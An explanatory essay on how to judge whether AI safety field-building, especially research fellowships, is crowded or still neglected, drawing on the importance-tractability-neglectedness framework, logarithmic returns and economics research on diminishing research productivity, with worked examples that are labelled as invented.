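# Crowdedness in AI safety field-building: how to judge whether a fast-growing area is still neglected

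## What does it mean for an area to be crowded, neglected or saturated?

AI safety field-building is the work of recruiting, training, connecting and funding people who work on the risks of advanced AI. Field-builders run courses and fellowships, give career advice, make grants and help new organisations start. They leave most of the field's research and policy work to others. As their programmes multiply, founders and funders have to judge whether one more would still add much. The terms they use, "crowded", "neglected" and "saturated", come largely from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money or work does the most good. People often use these terms loosely.

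Suppose that in autumn 2026 someone is planning a new fellowship, a selective, time-limited programme in which participants do supervised work to enter the field. It would start in early 2027 and offer thirty participants a stipend and a mentor each. Other organisations have already announced fellowships for the same months. MATS, a large research fellowship, runs for 12 weeks from January 19 to April 10, and Cambridge ERA:AI runs for ten weeks from January 18 to March 26. Iliad (2026), whose fellows work on applied mathematics for AI alignment, has added three cohorts to the one it had already planned for the autumn, and its November cohort lasts until February 5. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* page lists an eight-week fellowship in San Francisco from February 1. All four will be in session in the first week of February. OpenAI has also opened a safety fellowship.

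She cannot tell from that list alone whether her fellowship would bring new people into AI safety or compete for the same applicants and mentors. The totals do not settle the question either. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the number of people finishing research fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500, which suggests ample supply. It also cites its author's unpublished research, which found acceptance rates below 3% for many of these programmes and suggests a shortage of places. But someone who applies to ten fellowships is counted in all ten acceptance rates, so low rates may overstate how many people are waiting for a place.

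### One person's way into the field

Asya Bergal makes grants at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Her article *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* includes several short career histories ("capacity-building" is her team's name for field-building). One is about Adam, who had long thought that superintelligence would be frightening but did not expect it in his lifetime. At college he joined an introductory reading group run by Harvard's AI safety student group, and made most of his close friends there. At one of the group's retreats he met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. He then applied to MATS, did the fellowship at Redwood, took time off from his degree to stay on, and has worked there since.

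Someone without such a student group nearby can begin online. BlueDot Impact offers free introductory courses of 25 to 40 hours, which students complete in one intensive week or over several weeks. The fellowship stage costs far more per person. MATS pays its fellows $6,400 a month, covers their housing, meals and travel, and gives those on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for computing. It also finds fellows mentors at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood and elsewhere.

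Other people in Bergal's collection were helped by other kinds of organisation. Catherine found 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, online before university. She then joined a student group at Oxford, did two fellowships and took a post at Open Philanthropy. Marius got a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to do safety research alongside his doctorate, paused the doctorate, went through MATS in early 2023 and founded Apollo, a research organisation. People who want to start organisations can now also get help from incubators. Catalyze Impact accepts people who do not yet have an idea, according to LessWrong's *AI safety and entrepreneurship* page. BlueDot Impact runs a five-day trial of founding with up to $200,000 in funding, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, houses three to six founding teams at a time for six months.

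Grantmakers fund most of these. Bergal's team alone gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and its largest grantees include MATS, BlueDot, Constellation and 80,000 Hours. Her employer, Coefficient Giving, has also begun to recruit founders itself through *Project Tailwind*. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* also counts event organisers, shared workspaces and public communication as field-building work.

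Bergal asked for these histories from people whose work she already rated highly, so they describe successful paths and are little evidence of how often people succeed. They also show how one person can be counted several times. A student group, a retreat and a fellowship could each list Adam as someone they had brought into AI safety, even though the field had gained only one researcher.

### Three words that come apart

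Crowdedness is the amount of money and labour already going to an area, regardless of the area's importance. We can measure it in dollars a year or in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where two half-time staff count as one FTE.

"Neglected" has two senses. The EA Forum's *Neglectedness* entry measures a problem's neglectedness by the resources it currently receives, and gives "uncrowdedness" as another name for it. In ordinary English, a neglected garden is one that gets less care than it should. Michael Wiebe, in *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework*, objects to using the word for both. If "neglected" means "improperly ignored", a neglected cause deserves more effort by definition. The advice to look for neglected causes is then circular, because nobody can follow it without first working out what each cause deserves. Wiebe therefore proposes "crowdedness" for the amount of resources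 alone and keeps importance as a separate quantity.

Published advice uses both senses, sometimes within one organisation. 80,000 Hours' method for comparing problems measures neglectedness by counting dollars and staff. But 80,000 Hours calls field-building "badly neglected" on the grounds that many people now in research and policy jobs would do more good as field-builders, and that organisations struggle to hire for field-building posts. That claim is about what the work merits, so a count of existing programmes could not refute it by itself.

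An area may be uncrowded because others have overlooked it, or because there is little anyone can do there. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the example of ageing, which accounts for almost two thirds of ill health worldwide, yet only a tiny number of institutes work on its causes. Many scientists stay away because they think the problem is very hard, and if they are right, the lack of researchers is a poor reason to enter the area. The article accepts that neglect is a good sign only where others have bad reasons for staying out, such as caring too little about the people who would benefit.

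Conversely, a crowded area can still merit more funding. Governments and large foundations already pay for the mass immunisation of children, and 80,000 Hours infers that it is less likely to be a top opportunity for future donors. Wiebe replies that this follows only if other things are equal. If two causes respond to money in the same way, an extra dollar will do less good in the one with more funding. But if one cause is more important or more tractable, an extra dollar can do more good there even if it is more crowded. His example of a cause whose position changed is AI risk, which may have been the best use of an extra dollar in 2013 and a less good one after OpenAI's arrival brought in more funding. He thinks any claim that a cause is the top priority should include the qualifier "given current funding levels".

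A kind of project is saturated when one more of it adds little that would not have happened anyway. A field can therefore be small for its task and still have all the programmes of one type that it can use. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate by two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 as fellows in anything else. Even if research fellowships were saturated, a programme for journalists or operations staff might not be. Constellation makes a similar distinction among services for founders. It sees "plenty of support for people exploring ideas" but a gap afterwards, when a team has settled on a plan but lacks staff and contacts. Constellation is advertising a programme for that gap, so its view needs support from someone with less at stake.

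Whether an area looks neglected depends a lot on how one defines it. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to look better than a broad one, and that anyone who wants to can make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. The planner with thirty places could define her area as AI safety, field-building, or winter research fellowships, and get a different answer each time. She has to use the same definition when she asks how much the area matters and when she counts the resources it already receives.

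### The three-factor framework

The usual way to combine these considerations is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out the quantitative version for 80,000 Hours in late 2014, according to the EA Forum's history of it. 80,000 Hours calls the factors scale, solvability and neglectedness. Each is a ratio:

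- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra unit of resources

A unit of resources may be a dollar or a year of someone's work. Multiplying the three gives

(good done ÷ % solved) × (% solved ÷ % increase) × (% increase ÷ extra unit) = good done ÷ extra unit.

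"Percentage solved" and "percentage increase" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so both cancel. This leaves the good that one more unit would do, which is what a donor or job-seeker wants to know.

The third factor, neglectedness in the formal sense, is the fraction by which one more unit of resources increases an area's total. If the area already receives R units, that fraction is 1/R, or 100/R as a percentage. This definition includes no judgement about what the area deserves.

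Suppose that completely solving a hypothetical problem would do 1,000 units of good, or 10 for each percent solved, and that doubling the effort would solve 10% of it, so each 1% increase solves roughly 0.1%. If the area receives $50 million a year, an extra $1 million is a 2% increase and does 10 × 0.1 × 2 = 2 units of good. If the area grows to $200 million, the same $1 million is a 0.5% increase and does half a unit. The fourfold growth cuts the value of the next million to a quarter if tractability stays the same, which is an assumption about the shape of the returns curve.

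Areas can differ greatly in this third factor. By 80,000 Hours' figures, about $300 billion a year goes to global health and under $100 million to the fight against factory farming. To keep such numbers manageable, the organisation scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points represent a tenfold difference, and adds the scores instead of multiplying the ratios. An area with $10 million in annual spending gets 8 points, one with $100 million gets 6 and one with $1 billion gets 4. A higher score means a less crowded area, although the column is headed "Crowdedness Score". By 80,000 Hours' count, the number of people working full-time on AI safety grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, so the proportional increase from adding one more person is now roughly thirty times smaller.

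The scores are less exact than they look. 80,000 Hours treats a gap of three points or fewer between two problems' totals as a close call, and tractability scores rest mostly on judgement. People also dispute how well the amount of existing work predicts the value of more. The framework has nevertheless shaped large budgets. Oehlsen (2024), in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, describes how Open Philanthropy used it in its global health and wellbeing grants, together with a second rule called equalising marginal returns. Under this rule, a funder moves money towards the areas where an extra dollar does the most good, until an extra dollar would do equal good in all of them.

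### The next project and the average project

Marginal value is the good done by the next unit of money or labour. It is usually lower than the average value of the units so far, because people tend to take the opportunities that do the most good per unit first. Each further unit then adds less than the one before, a pattern called diminishing returns.

Invented figures for the planner's case show how far apart the two values can be. Four existing fellowships cost a total of $4.8 million a year and bring 60 people a year into AI safety jobs who would otherwise have done something else. The average cost is $80,000 per person added. She opens a fifth fellowship for $1.2 million, and 15 of her 30 fellows take safety jobs, so her cost per person also appears to be $80,000. But ten of the 15 had turned down offers from the older fellowships and would have reached the same jobs through them. The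 places they turned down went to lower-ranked applicants, two of whom found safety jobs as a result. Her fellowship therefore added seven people, five directly and two indirectly, at about $171,000 each.

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the project, and here it includes the ten who would have arrived anyway. Displacement is the part of a project's apparent output that it takes from other projects, and it accounts for the difference between the 15 on her list and the seven she added. A funder who looked only at the average cost per researcher across all five programmes would see it rise from $80,000 to about $90,000, and might miss that each researcher added by the fifth fellowship cost about $171,000. The fellowship could still be worth funding if an additional safety researcher is worth more than that to the funder and no other use of the money does better.

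In practice, programmes rarely know what would have happened without them. BlueDot Impact states that 25% of its graduates find impactful roles within six months of a course, but that includes graduates who would have found such a role anyway. 80,000 Hours tries to correct for this. Nearly 1,000 of the more than 7,000 people BlueDot had reached were in full-time AI safety jobs, and 80,000 Hours reasons that if the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot was responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an unmeasured assumption. At 3% the total would be about 30 careers, which is still a lot for a team of seven.

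Both calculations assume that the field has a job for each extra person. If employers can supervise only a fixed number of newcomers, supervision is the bottleneck, the scarce input that limits output however much of the other inputs is added. Another fellowship would then mostly change which applicants get the jobs, and its benefit would come from matching people to jobs better. Fellowships as a group would have little room for more funding (money they could still use at an acceptable level of cost-effectiveness) until someone trained or hired more supervisors.

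## Why does one more project usually add less as a field grows?

People tend to start with the opportunities that yield the most for the resources required, leaving less productive ones for later projects. This depletion of "low-hanging fruit" is one cause of diminishing returns, though people often use the two terms as synonyms. Returns can also diminish while good opportunities remain. Two teams may unknowingly do the same work. More people may have to share a fixed input, such as the time of a few experienced supervisors. Newcomers may also, on average, be less suited to the work than the people who came before them.

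The remedy depends on the cause. If researchers have already answered the easy questions, coordination won't help, but new questions can replace them. For instance, a new generation of AI models may behave in ways nobody has studied yet. Coordination can fix duplication, because teams can divide the work once they know about each other. If the planner with thirty fellowship places expects her fellows to work on exhausted questions, she should choose newer ones. If her fellowship would compete with three others for the same mentors in February, she could move it to another month.

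### The law of logarithmic returns

When people take the best opportunities first, how steeply returns fall depends on how much the opportunities differ. In *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that in areas with many different problems, the total benefit tends to grow with the logarithm of the resources invested. He mainly had research fields in mind, but also lobbying for a range of policy changes and successive improvements in an industry.

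In a companion post, Cotton-Barratt derives the law from three assumptions about the problems in an area. The first is that their difficulty, measured by the work needed to solve them, is spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, so about as many problems take ten years as take a hundred. The second is that harder problems are not systematically more or less valuable than easier ones. The third is that no single problem is so valuable that solving it would outweigh everything else.

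Suppose an area has ten problems that take one researcher-year each, ten that take ten years and ten that take a hundred, and that solving any of them does one unit of good. Researchers who start with the easiest problems solve the first ten in 10 researcher-years, the next ten in 100 and the last ten in 1,000. Each batch does as much good as the one before but takes ten times as much work.

If B is the total benefit so far and R is the total effort so far, the law is

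B = a log R + c,

where a reflects how much the area has to offer and c is a constant. With natural logarithms, the marginal value of effort is the slope of this curve, a/R. Doubling R halves it.

R is all the effort ever put into the area, not the number of people working in it this year. If 100 people have worked in a field for ten years, R is 1,000 researcher-years. If the field then doubles its staff to 200, R reaches 1,200 a year later, and the value of one more researcher-year has fallen by a sixth rather than by half. Yearly headcount is a good substitute for R only if a field has grown at a steady rate for a long time. In a field that has doubled every year, for example, the latest year's work is about half of all the work ever done, so headcount and R double together.

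When a field's inputs R grow exponentially, for example by doubling every two years, log R rises by a fixed amount in each two-year period, and so does B. The field makes steady progress, although each period takes twice the inputs of the last. Cotton-Barratt uses this to estimate the value of a from a field's past. In his illustration, investment in medical research rises by 3% a year while research adds six months to healthy life expectancy every decade. Each 3% increase in total effort then adds about 0.6 months, and a doubling would add about 14. He wants this estimate because other people would probably do most research later if nobody did it now. The value of doing it now is therefore the extra progress at each later date, which is less than the full value of the result.

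Researchers do not know in advance which problems are easy or valuable. Cotton-Barratt compares researchers who know everything, and start with the problems that offer the most benefit for the effort they take, with researchers who know nothing and spread their effort equally over all problems. Returns are roughly logarithmic for both, but they fall more slowly for the ignorant researchers. He modelled 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Doubling effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut marginal value by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 under the logarithmic law. With 200 such problems, the factor was 1.9. He suspects that this gap is mostly an artefact of the model, because effort on a fixed list concentrates on fewer and fewer remaining problems, whereas in most real fields more work leads people to take up more questions.

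New questions also change which R is relevant, because a single R for the whole field can hide differences in what extra work is worth on old and new problems. Suppose a new kind of AI system opens up a set of problems as rich as the old set, and researchers have put 4,000 researcher-years into the old problems and 500 into the new ones. One more researcher-year is then worth a/4,000 on the old problems and a/500 on the new ones, or eight times as much.

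Cotton-Barratt calls his result a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one, as a good first approximation. He expects returns to be above the logarithmic curve early in a field's life and below it near the end. He also assumes the problems are one-off and unlike one another. AI safety research fits that description fairly well, but a group of fellowships that train similar people in similar ways does not. Returns to those fellowships fall mainly because they draw on the same applicants, mentors and jobs, which his derivation does not cover.

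### From 1,000 to 4,000 researcher-years

Total benefit could also grow with √R (square-root returns) or in proportion to R (linear returns). The table compares the three curves for a field whose cumulative effort rises from 1,000 to 4,000 researcher-years. In each case, the next researcher-year after the first 1,000 does 8 invented units of good.

| Returns | Total benefit | Marginal value | At 1,000 | At 4,000 |
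|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | a log R + c | a/R | 8 | 2 |
| Square-root | b√R | b/(2√R) | 8 | 4 |
| Linear | kR | k | 8 | 8 |

When a field quadruples in size, the marginal value of another researcher-year falls to a quarter under logarithmic returns, falls to a half under square-root returns, and stays the same under linear returns. A donor who knows only that the field has quadrupled could therefore misjudge how much the next researcher-year will add by a factor of four.

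The 3,000 added researcher-years do about 11,000 units of good under logarithmic returns, 16,000 under square-root returns and 24,000 under linear returns. So even under logarithmic returns, which diminish fastest of the three, the expansion does almost half the good it would have done under linear returns. But the next researcher-year would then add only 2 units, compared with an average of nearly 4 over the whole expansion.

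### Counts of discoveries

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had proposed a logarithmic law of returns to science in his 1978 book *Scientific Progress*. By Cotton-Barratt's account, Rescher observed that the number of first-rate discoveries rises steadily while the resources of science grow exponentially. He inferred that returns must be logarithmic, and suggested the limits of scientific instruments as one explanation. Cotton-Barratt instead derived his prediction from a model, and came across Rescher's book only afterwards. He adds that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has also risen roughly in a straight line despite exponentially growing resources.

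Two people reached the same law independently, which is some evidence for it, but the historical pattern cannot identify the cause. Any output that rises steadily while inputs grow exponentially will fit a logarithmic curve, whether the reason is exhausted opportunities, duplicated work or stricter rules for approving drugs. Cotton-Barratt says it is unclear whether low-hanging fruit explains the whole pattern in drug approvals. Historians also have to judge which discoveries are "first-rate", and if they choose a similar number from each decade, that choice will itself produce a straight line.

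In *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, Wagner-Döbler (2001) tested Rescher's logarithmic law on publication data from nineteenth-century mathematics and physics, comparing the number of people working in each discipline with the number of first-rate contributors. The law held except in the disciplines' early phases, where a square-root law seemed to fit better. Returns also grew more slowly at higher standards of quality, as Rescher had predicted. But the relation between the two numbers fluctuated strongly over time, and Wagner-Döbler found constant or increasing returns for new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics.

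AI safety is a young field, so his result is a reason to consider using the square-root curve. In the example above, that would double the value of one more researcher-year at the 4,000 mark, from 2 units to 4. But the evidence is thin, since it comes from the early phases of two nineteenth-century disciplines, and Cotton-Barratt doubts how well a count of leading contributors measures a field's progress.

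### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known modern evidence is an economics paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which examines research productivity in a range of industries, products and firms. The paper defines productivity as the growth rate of some output, such as crop yields, divided by the effective number of researchers working to raise it. That number is research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers, so that higher pay does not count as more research.

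The paper's most famous case is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research productivity on this measure fell by about 7% a year. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a magazine article that disputes the paper's conclusion, summarises the other cases. Yields of major American crops grew at about 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009, while research on them grew between sixfold and 24-fold depending on the crop. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 20-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed.

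These results depend on counting progress in percentages. *Should-Read*, a short Equitable Growth comment on the working-paper version, asks why that should be the benchmark. For chips, the choice of unit determines whether returns fell or rose. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, a more than two-million-fold increase. The percentage gain per researcher fell to an eighteenth of its initial level, but the number of transistors each researcher added per chip in a year therefore rose more than 100,000-fold. AI safety has no agreed unit of progress, so nobody can apply a figure such as 7% a year to it.

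Some of the measured decline may come from a fall in researchers' average ability. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) reports that the share of American workers employed in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the ablest researchers tend to enter first, such an expansion lowers the average. The paper tests this with earnings data and finds that people who left research had earned less than the researchers who stayed. This suggests that those on the margin between research and other work were less able than the average researcher. Using these data and a model of how people choose careers, the paper estimates that researchers' average ability fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college.

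The estimate relies on earnings to measure research ability, and on a model to cover earlier years that lack detailed data. Ekerdt and Wu also cite Danish evidence that the average IQ of doctoral students fell substantially when Denmark expanded its doctoral programmes after 2002. They call this kind of diminishing return transitional, because it fades once the research share of the workforce stops rising. The loss of easy ideas would continue after that. In a young field, average ability could even rise for a while if better salaries and more places attracted able people who had previously stayed away.

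*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) challenges the claim about ideas more directly. Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth, so their measure of research productivity would fall if, say, plant breeders kept producing better seeds but farmers did not buy them. Fort and colleagues count patents instead. Across all American firms over 45 years, they found that the average number of patents per unit of research input had risen. Firms that patented more still became more productive, much as before, but average growth had declined after controlling for patents.

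One objection is that firms may now patent more trivial inventions. Asterisk reports that a 2025 version of the paper checked this by counting "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Firms produced three times as many of these per research dollar as in 1977. The data varied too much to be sure that ordinary patents per dollar had risen, by an estimated 50%, but they ruled out the steep fall that Bloom and colleagues' account would imply. However, the stock-market value of the average patent has fallen. The article attributes this to markets that no longer reward the best firms, but less useful patents could also explain it.

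It has taken more and more researchers to sustain the same percentage growth, and economists disagree about why. The reason would matter to a field-builder. If AI safety research had become harder, a donor might look for newer questions. If good findings were accumulating unused, people who could persuade AI developers or governments to adopt them would add more than another group of researchers.

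### Too many people at once

Growth economists have a separate term for duplication. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, set out a model in the tradition that Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, helped to develop. Leaving out some details, and writing S for the research effort in a given year and A for the stock of existing ideas, it is

new ideas per year = δ × S^λ × A^φ,

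where δ sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and represents what the authors call the "stepping on toes" effect. At λ = 1, twice the effort produces twice the ideas. Below 1, some of the added effort duplicates other work. With an invented λ of 0.5, a fourfold increase in yearly effort only doubles the number of new ideas, so the average researcher produces half as many.

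The other exponent, φ (phi), describes how existing ideas affect the discovery of new ones. Existing ideas can help researchers by giving them something to build on, or they can leave fewer good ideas to discover, which Ekerdt and Wu call "fishing out". If fishing out is the stronger effect, φ is negative. Researchers who spread the same work over more years would step on fewer toes, but they would still use up the low-hanging fruit.

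Jones and Williams say duplication can be accidental, as when two people separately discover the same improvement in inkjet printing, or deliberate, as when firms race to patent a more powerful chip. Sharing plans prevents accidental duplication but does little to stop a race, because each competitor already knows about the others and wants to be first. Few AI safety researchers compete for patents, but they do compete for credit, so a shared list of projects might remove less duplication than its organisers hope.

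Duplication also does not prove that a field has too many people. When Jones and Williams fitted their model to economic data, they found that private firms typically do too little research, even after accounting for duplication. Firms capture only part of the benefit of what they invent, so they stop investing too soon. The only exceptions arose when duplication was extremely strong and real interest rates were also very high. The same reasoning may apply to AI safety work, which has even fewer paying customers, though the calibration did not cover charities.

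People in a growing field also have to share readers' attention. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects. They argue that when too many papers appear at once, overloaded readers and reviewers fall back on work they already know, and authors tie their papers to famous ones to get published. They also argue that so many new ideas then compete for attention that none gathers enough readers to spread.

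The citation patterns fit this account. When electrical and electronic engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 0.1% received 5.7%, and the less-cited half's share fell from 43.7% to slightly above 20%. Across all subjects, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers changed much less from year to year in large fields than in small ones. Chu and Evans also used a disruption score, which is high when later authors cite a paper without citing the work it built on. They estimate that 8.8% of papers reach the top 5% of disruption scores in a field with 1,000 papers a year, 3.6% in one with 10,000 and 0.6% in one with 100,000.

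Multiplying those shares by the number of papers gives about 88, 360 and 600 highly disruptive papers a year. On these figures, a larger field produces more disruptive work, but it publishes many more papers for each disruptive one. The second tenfold increase in papers adds slightly fewer disruptive papers than the first. The calculation is rough because it uses trend estimates that pool very different subjects.

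Citations are also an imperfect measure of progress, and something other than field size may explain why they change. In their supplement, Chu and Evans consider whether fields settle on a fruitful set of core papers as they mature, and grow as a result. They found that size had an effect even after accounting for time, and that even veteran scholars cited the classics more as their fields grew. But they accept that they cannot rule out other causes. If attention is the problem, good reviews or a selective journal might help a field more than another hundred papers.

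### When returns rise at first

Very small areas can have the opposite problem. In *A cause can be too neglected*, Šimčikas (2020) describes finding issues on which almost nobody worked, such as baitfish and rodents fed to pet snakes. He came to see this neglect as a disadvantage as well as an advantage. The first people in an area have to build up knowledge from nothing. They usually need a new organisation, in which everyone is a beginner and nobody can act as a mentor, and they have to raise money for a problem that donors have never heard of. Someone who wants to expand suicide hotlines can instead fund an existing organisation or learn from people who already run one.

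Set-up work can make returns rise before they fall. The first few researcher-years in a new area may produce little except background knowledge and trained people. Researchers in the next few years of work can use both while easy problems are still plentiful. Cotton-Barratt's curve leaves out this initial stage because in his model researchers can start solving problems at once.

Set-up costs matter within a single programme too. Suppose a fellowship spends $300,000 on a curriculum, an office and a network of mentors before the first fellow arrives, and then $30,000 on each fellow. The total cost per fellow is $60,000 with ten fellows, $40,000 with thirty and $33,000 with a hundred. Four separate programmes with 25 fellows each would pay the set-up cost four times and spend $42,000 per fellow. On these invented figures, enlarging one programme is cheaper than starting three more, but new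 programmes could narrow the gap by sharing a public curriculum, a common office or former fellows willing to mentor.

Some evidence suggests that research groups can be too small. *Are there scale economies in scientific production?* (2014) used survey data on German research groups in three fields. Returns to scale were increasing over some ranges of size and at least constant elsewhere, so some groups would have gained from growing. The study also found that groups would produce more in total if they specialised further, for example in research or in passing results on to users. Because it compared groups rather than whole fields, it is better evidence for enlarging teams than for adding more of them.

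Set-up costs are a weak reason to avoid new areas. Šimčikas himself calls his point a minor argument and says the value of finding out how promising a cause is can outweigh it. He also warns against dismissing a new cause because its first projects achieve little, and recommends asking what people could achieve there once someone has covered the set-up costs. For an ordinary research fellowship in 2026, earlier organisers have already covered many of them. Someone who starts the first fellowship of its kind has to cover more of them herself, so her first cohort may look expensive next to an established programme even if her fifth would not.

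## Does the amount of existing work predict the value of more?

Diminishing returns describe what happens to one area as it grows. As Wiebe argues, other things must be equal before we can infer that the next person will achieve less in whichever of two areas has more staff and money. People often make this inference, but other things are rarely equal, because the people who built up the larger area usually had reasons for choosing it.

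### Estimating the next project directly

To estimate tractability in the three-factor framework, an analyst estimates how much of the problem a given increase in resources, such as 10%, would solve. If the area receives $50 million a year, this is an estimate of what another $5 million would achieve. She could multiply it by the problem's importance to get the value of the extra money, and would need the $50 million figure only to convert between dollars and percentages.

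An evaluator could define tractability as the share of the problem that one more dollar would solve. Existing spending is then only one influence on tractability, alongside political opposition, the incentives of people who could fix the problem, and how much they need to coordinate. If she rates tractability this way and then marks an area down for being crowded, she counts the crowding twice.

Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, accepts that the product of the three factors equals expected value under certain idealised definitions. But the factors are then no longer rules of thumb, and he doubts that people typically use them this way. *Doing good badly*, a summary of Michael Plant's thesis, presents his more direct approach of comparing two causes by the cost-effectiveness of the best available interventions in each. One commenter objected that nobody knows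 in advance which interventions are best, but thought the full argument partly dealt with this.

Some large funders already make direct estimates. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes how Open Philanthropy does this for global health. Open Philanthropy measures good in units equal to the benefit of giving $1 to someone with an income of $50,000, and it values a year of healthy life at 100,000 units. In 2021 it set a threshold of 1,000 units per dollar for its grants, equivalent to a year of healthy life for every $100. None of these steps requires knowing how much others spend on the problem.

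Coefficient Giving, as the funder is now called, has used this method to compare very different areas. It calculated that many of its grants in science and American policy would do more than 100 units of good per dollar, but relatively few would reach 1,000. That is roughly the high-end estimate for the unfunded work of the top charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Some of the best uses for another dollar were therefore in global health, and a donor who avoided very crowded areas would have missed them. However, Coefficient Giving calls the calculations extraordinarily rough. GiveWell's charities are also a small part of global health, so they may be short of money even though the wider area is not.

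The value of more work is harder to estimate directly when nobody knows which interventions are effective. Few people could say what another $1,000 would do for AI safety research, and some find it easier to imagine the effect of doubling the field. But a good estimate of either effect depends on knowing what the additional people would do. In an area with only two researchers, doubling means hiring two more, and the result depends heavily on who they are.

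Tractability is typically the hardest of the three criteria for Open Philanthropy to assess, according to Oehlsen, and many potential causes fall in a vague middle range. When tractability scores barely differ, the ranking depends on importance and existing spending. Analysts therefore rely most on existing spending when they know least about what more spending would achieve. Defenders of the framework can reply that analysts most need a proxy in these cases.

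### Money that achieved little

Counting resources also gives every dollar the same weight. Suppose an area with logarithmic returns has received $100 million, of which $90 million went to approaches that do not work. Progress so far depends only on the other $10 million, so another $1 million spent on the approaches that work would do about ten times as much good as you would estimate from the $100 million total.

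But a newcomer who divides her money as everyone else did will waste nine-tenths of it, which exactly cancels the tenfold advantage. Total spending is therefore a fair guide for the typical newcomer, but too pessimistic for someone who can tell good approaches from bad ones. Anyone who enters a crowded area because others have spent badly there should be able to say what she would do differently and why others haven't done it.

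Some of the effort counted towards a problem may work in opposite directions. For example, some campaigners promote nuclear power to limit climate change, while others oppose it on environmental grounds. Both may count towards the resources devoted to climate change, although they partly undo each other's work.

Much of an area's total funding may also serve a different aim from the donor's own. American animal shelters and rescue groups raise about $2.8 billion a year, or $431 for each animal they take in, according to estimates in Oehlsen's article. Groups that campaign for farm animals in the United States raise about $90 million, or roughly one cent for each animal farmed there each year. Someone who cares most about factory farming would think animal welfare was crowded if she looked only at the combined figure. Many donors to shelters want to help cats and dogs, so they have not necessarily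 wasted their money.

In other cases, existing spending raises the value of further spending. A vaccine project protects nobody until it is finished. If it needs $100 million and has already spent $90 million, the last $10 million brings the whole benefit, provided that nobody else would have supplied it.

Donny Feng accepts neglectedness as a valid criterion when benefits are modular, additive and independent of one another, as they are with bed nets. In most areas, though, Feng expects returns to rise before they fall, because wider adoption, shared infrastructure and experience can make later work more effective.

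Feng's main example is solar power. Investment in renewable energy, mostly in solar, reached a record $386 billion in the first half of 2025, but solar still generates only about 7% of the world's electricity. Feng argues that more investment would lower costs and speed up adoption, so donors who avoid solar because it is crowded may be making a mistake. Solar has room to grow, but a donor also needs to know whether her money would make it grow faster. Governments and private investors may well supply the next billion dollars without her. She would have a better case for funding a project that helps solar spread but earns investors nothing.

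### When other funders choose well

Existing spending is least informative when other funders share a donor's values and put their money where it does the most good. Suppose causes A and B both have logarithmic returns, and A has importance 10 while B has importance 1. If a cause has already received R million dollars, another million does 10/R units of good in A or 1/R in B.

Funders have $110 million to divide between causes A and B. If they start with an equal split, another million would do about 0.18 units of good in A and 0.018 in B, so they move money from B to A. They stop when A has $100 million and B has $10 million. Another million would then do 0.1 units of good in either cause (10/100 in A and 1/10 in B), even though A has ten times as much money.

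| How funders divide $110 million | A receives | B receives | Marginal value in A | Marginal value in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to importance | $100 million | $10 million | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Equally | $55 million | $55 million | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| In inverse proportion to importance | $10 million | $100 million | 1 | 0.01 |

If funders had divided their money among causes in inverse proportion to importance, a donor who always chose the less crowded cause would do a hundred times better than one who chose the more crowded cause. She would gain nothing by following this rule if they had divided it in proportion to importance.

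Judging by neglectedness could even mislead the donor. A third cause might have a different returns curve, on which even the first million would do only 0.05 units of good. Well-informed funders would give it nothing, so it would be the most neglected of the three causes and also the worst place for her money.

The framework includes importance as well as neglectedness, but it compares causes correctly only if the person using it knows their importance as well as other funders do. Someone who enters an importance of 10 and existing spending of 100 for A, and 1 and 10 for B, will correctly find that they are equally good. A newcomer who rates the importance of both at 5 will calculate 5/100 for A and 5/10 for B, and conclude that B is ten times better. She mistakes the gap in spending for an oversight, when it was evidence that other funders knew something good about A.

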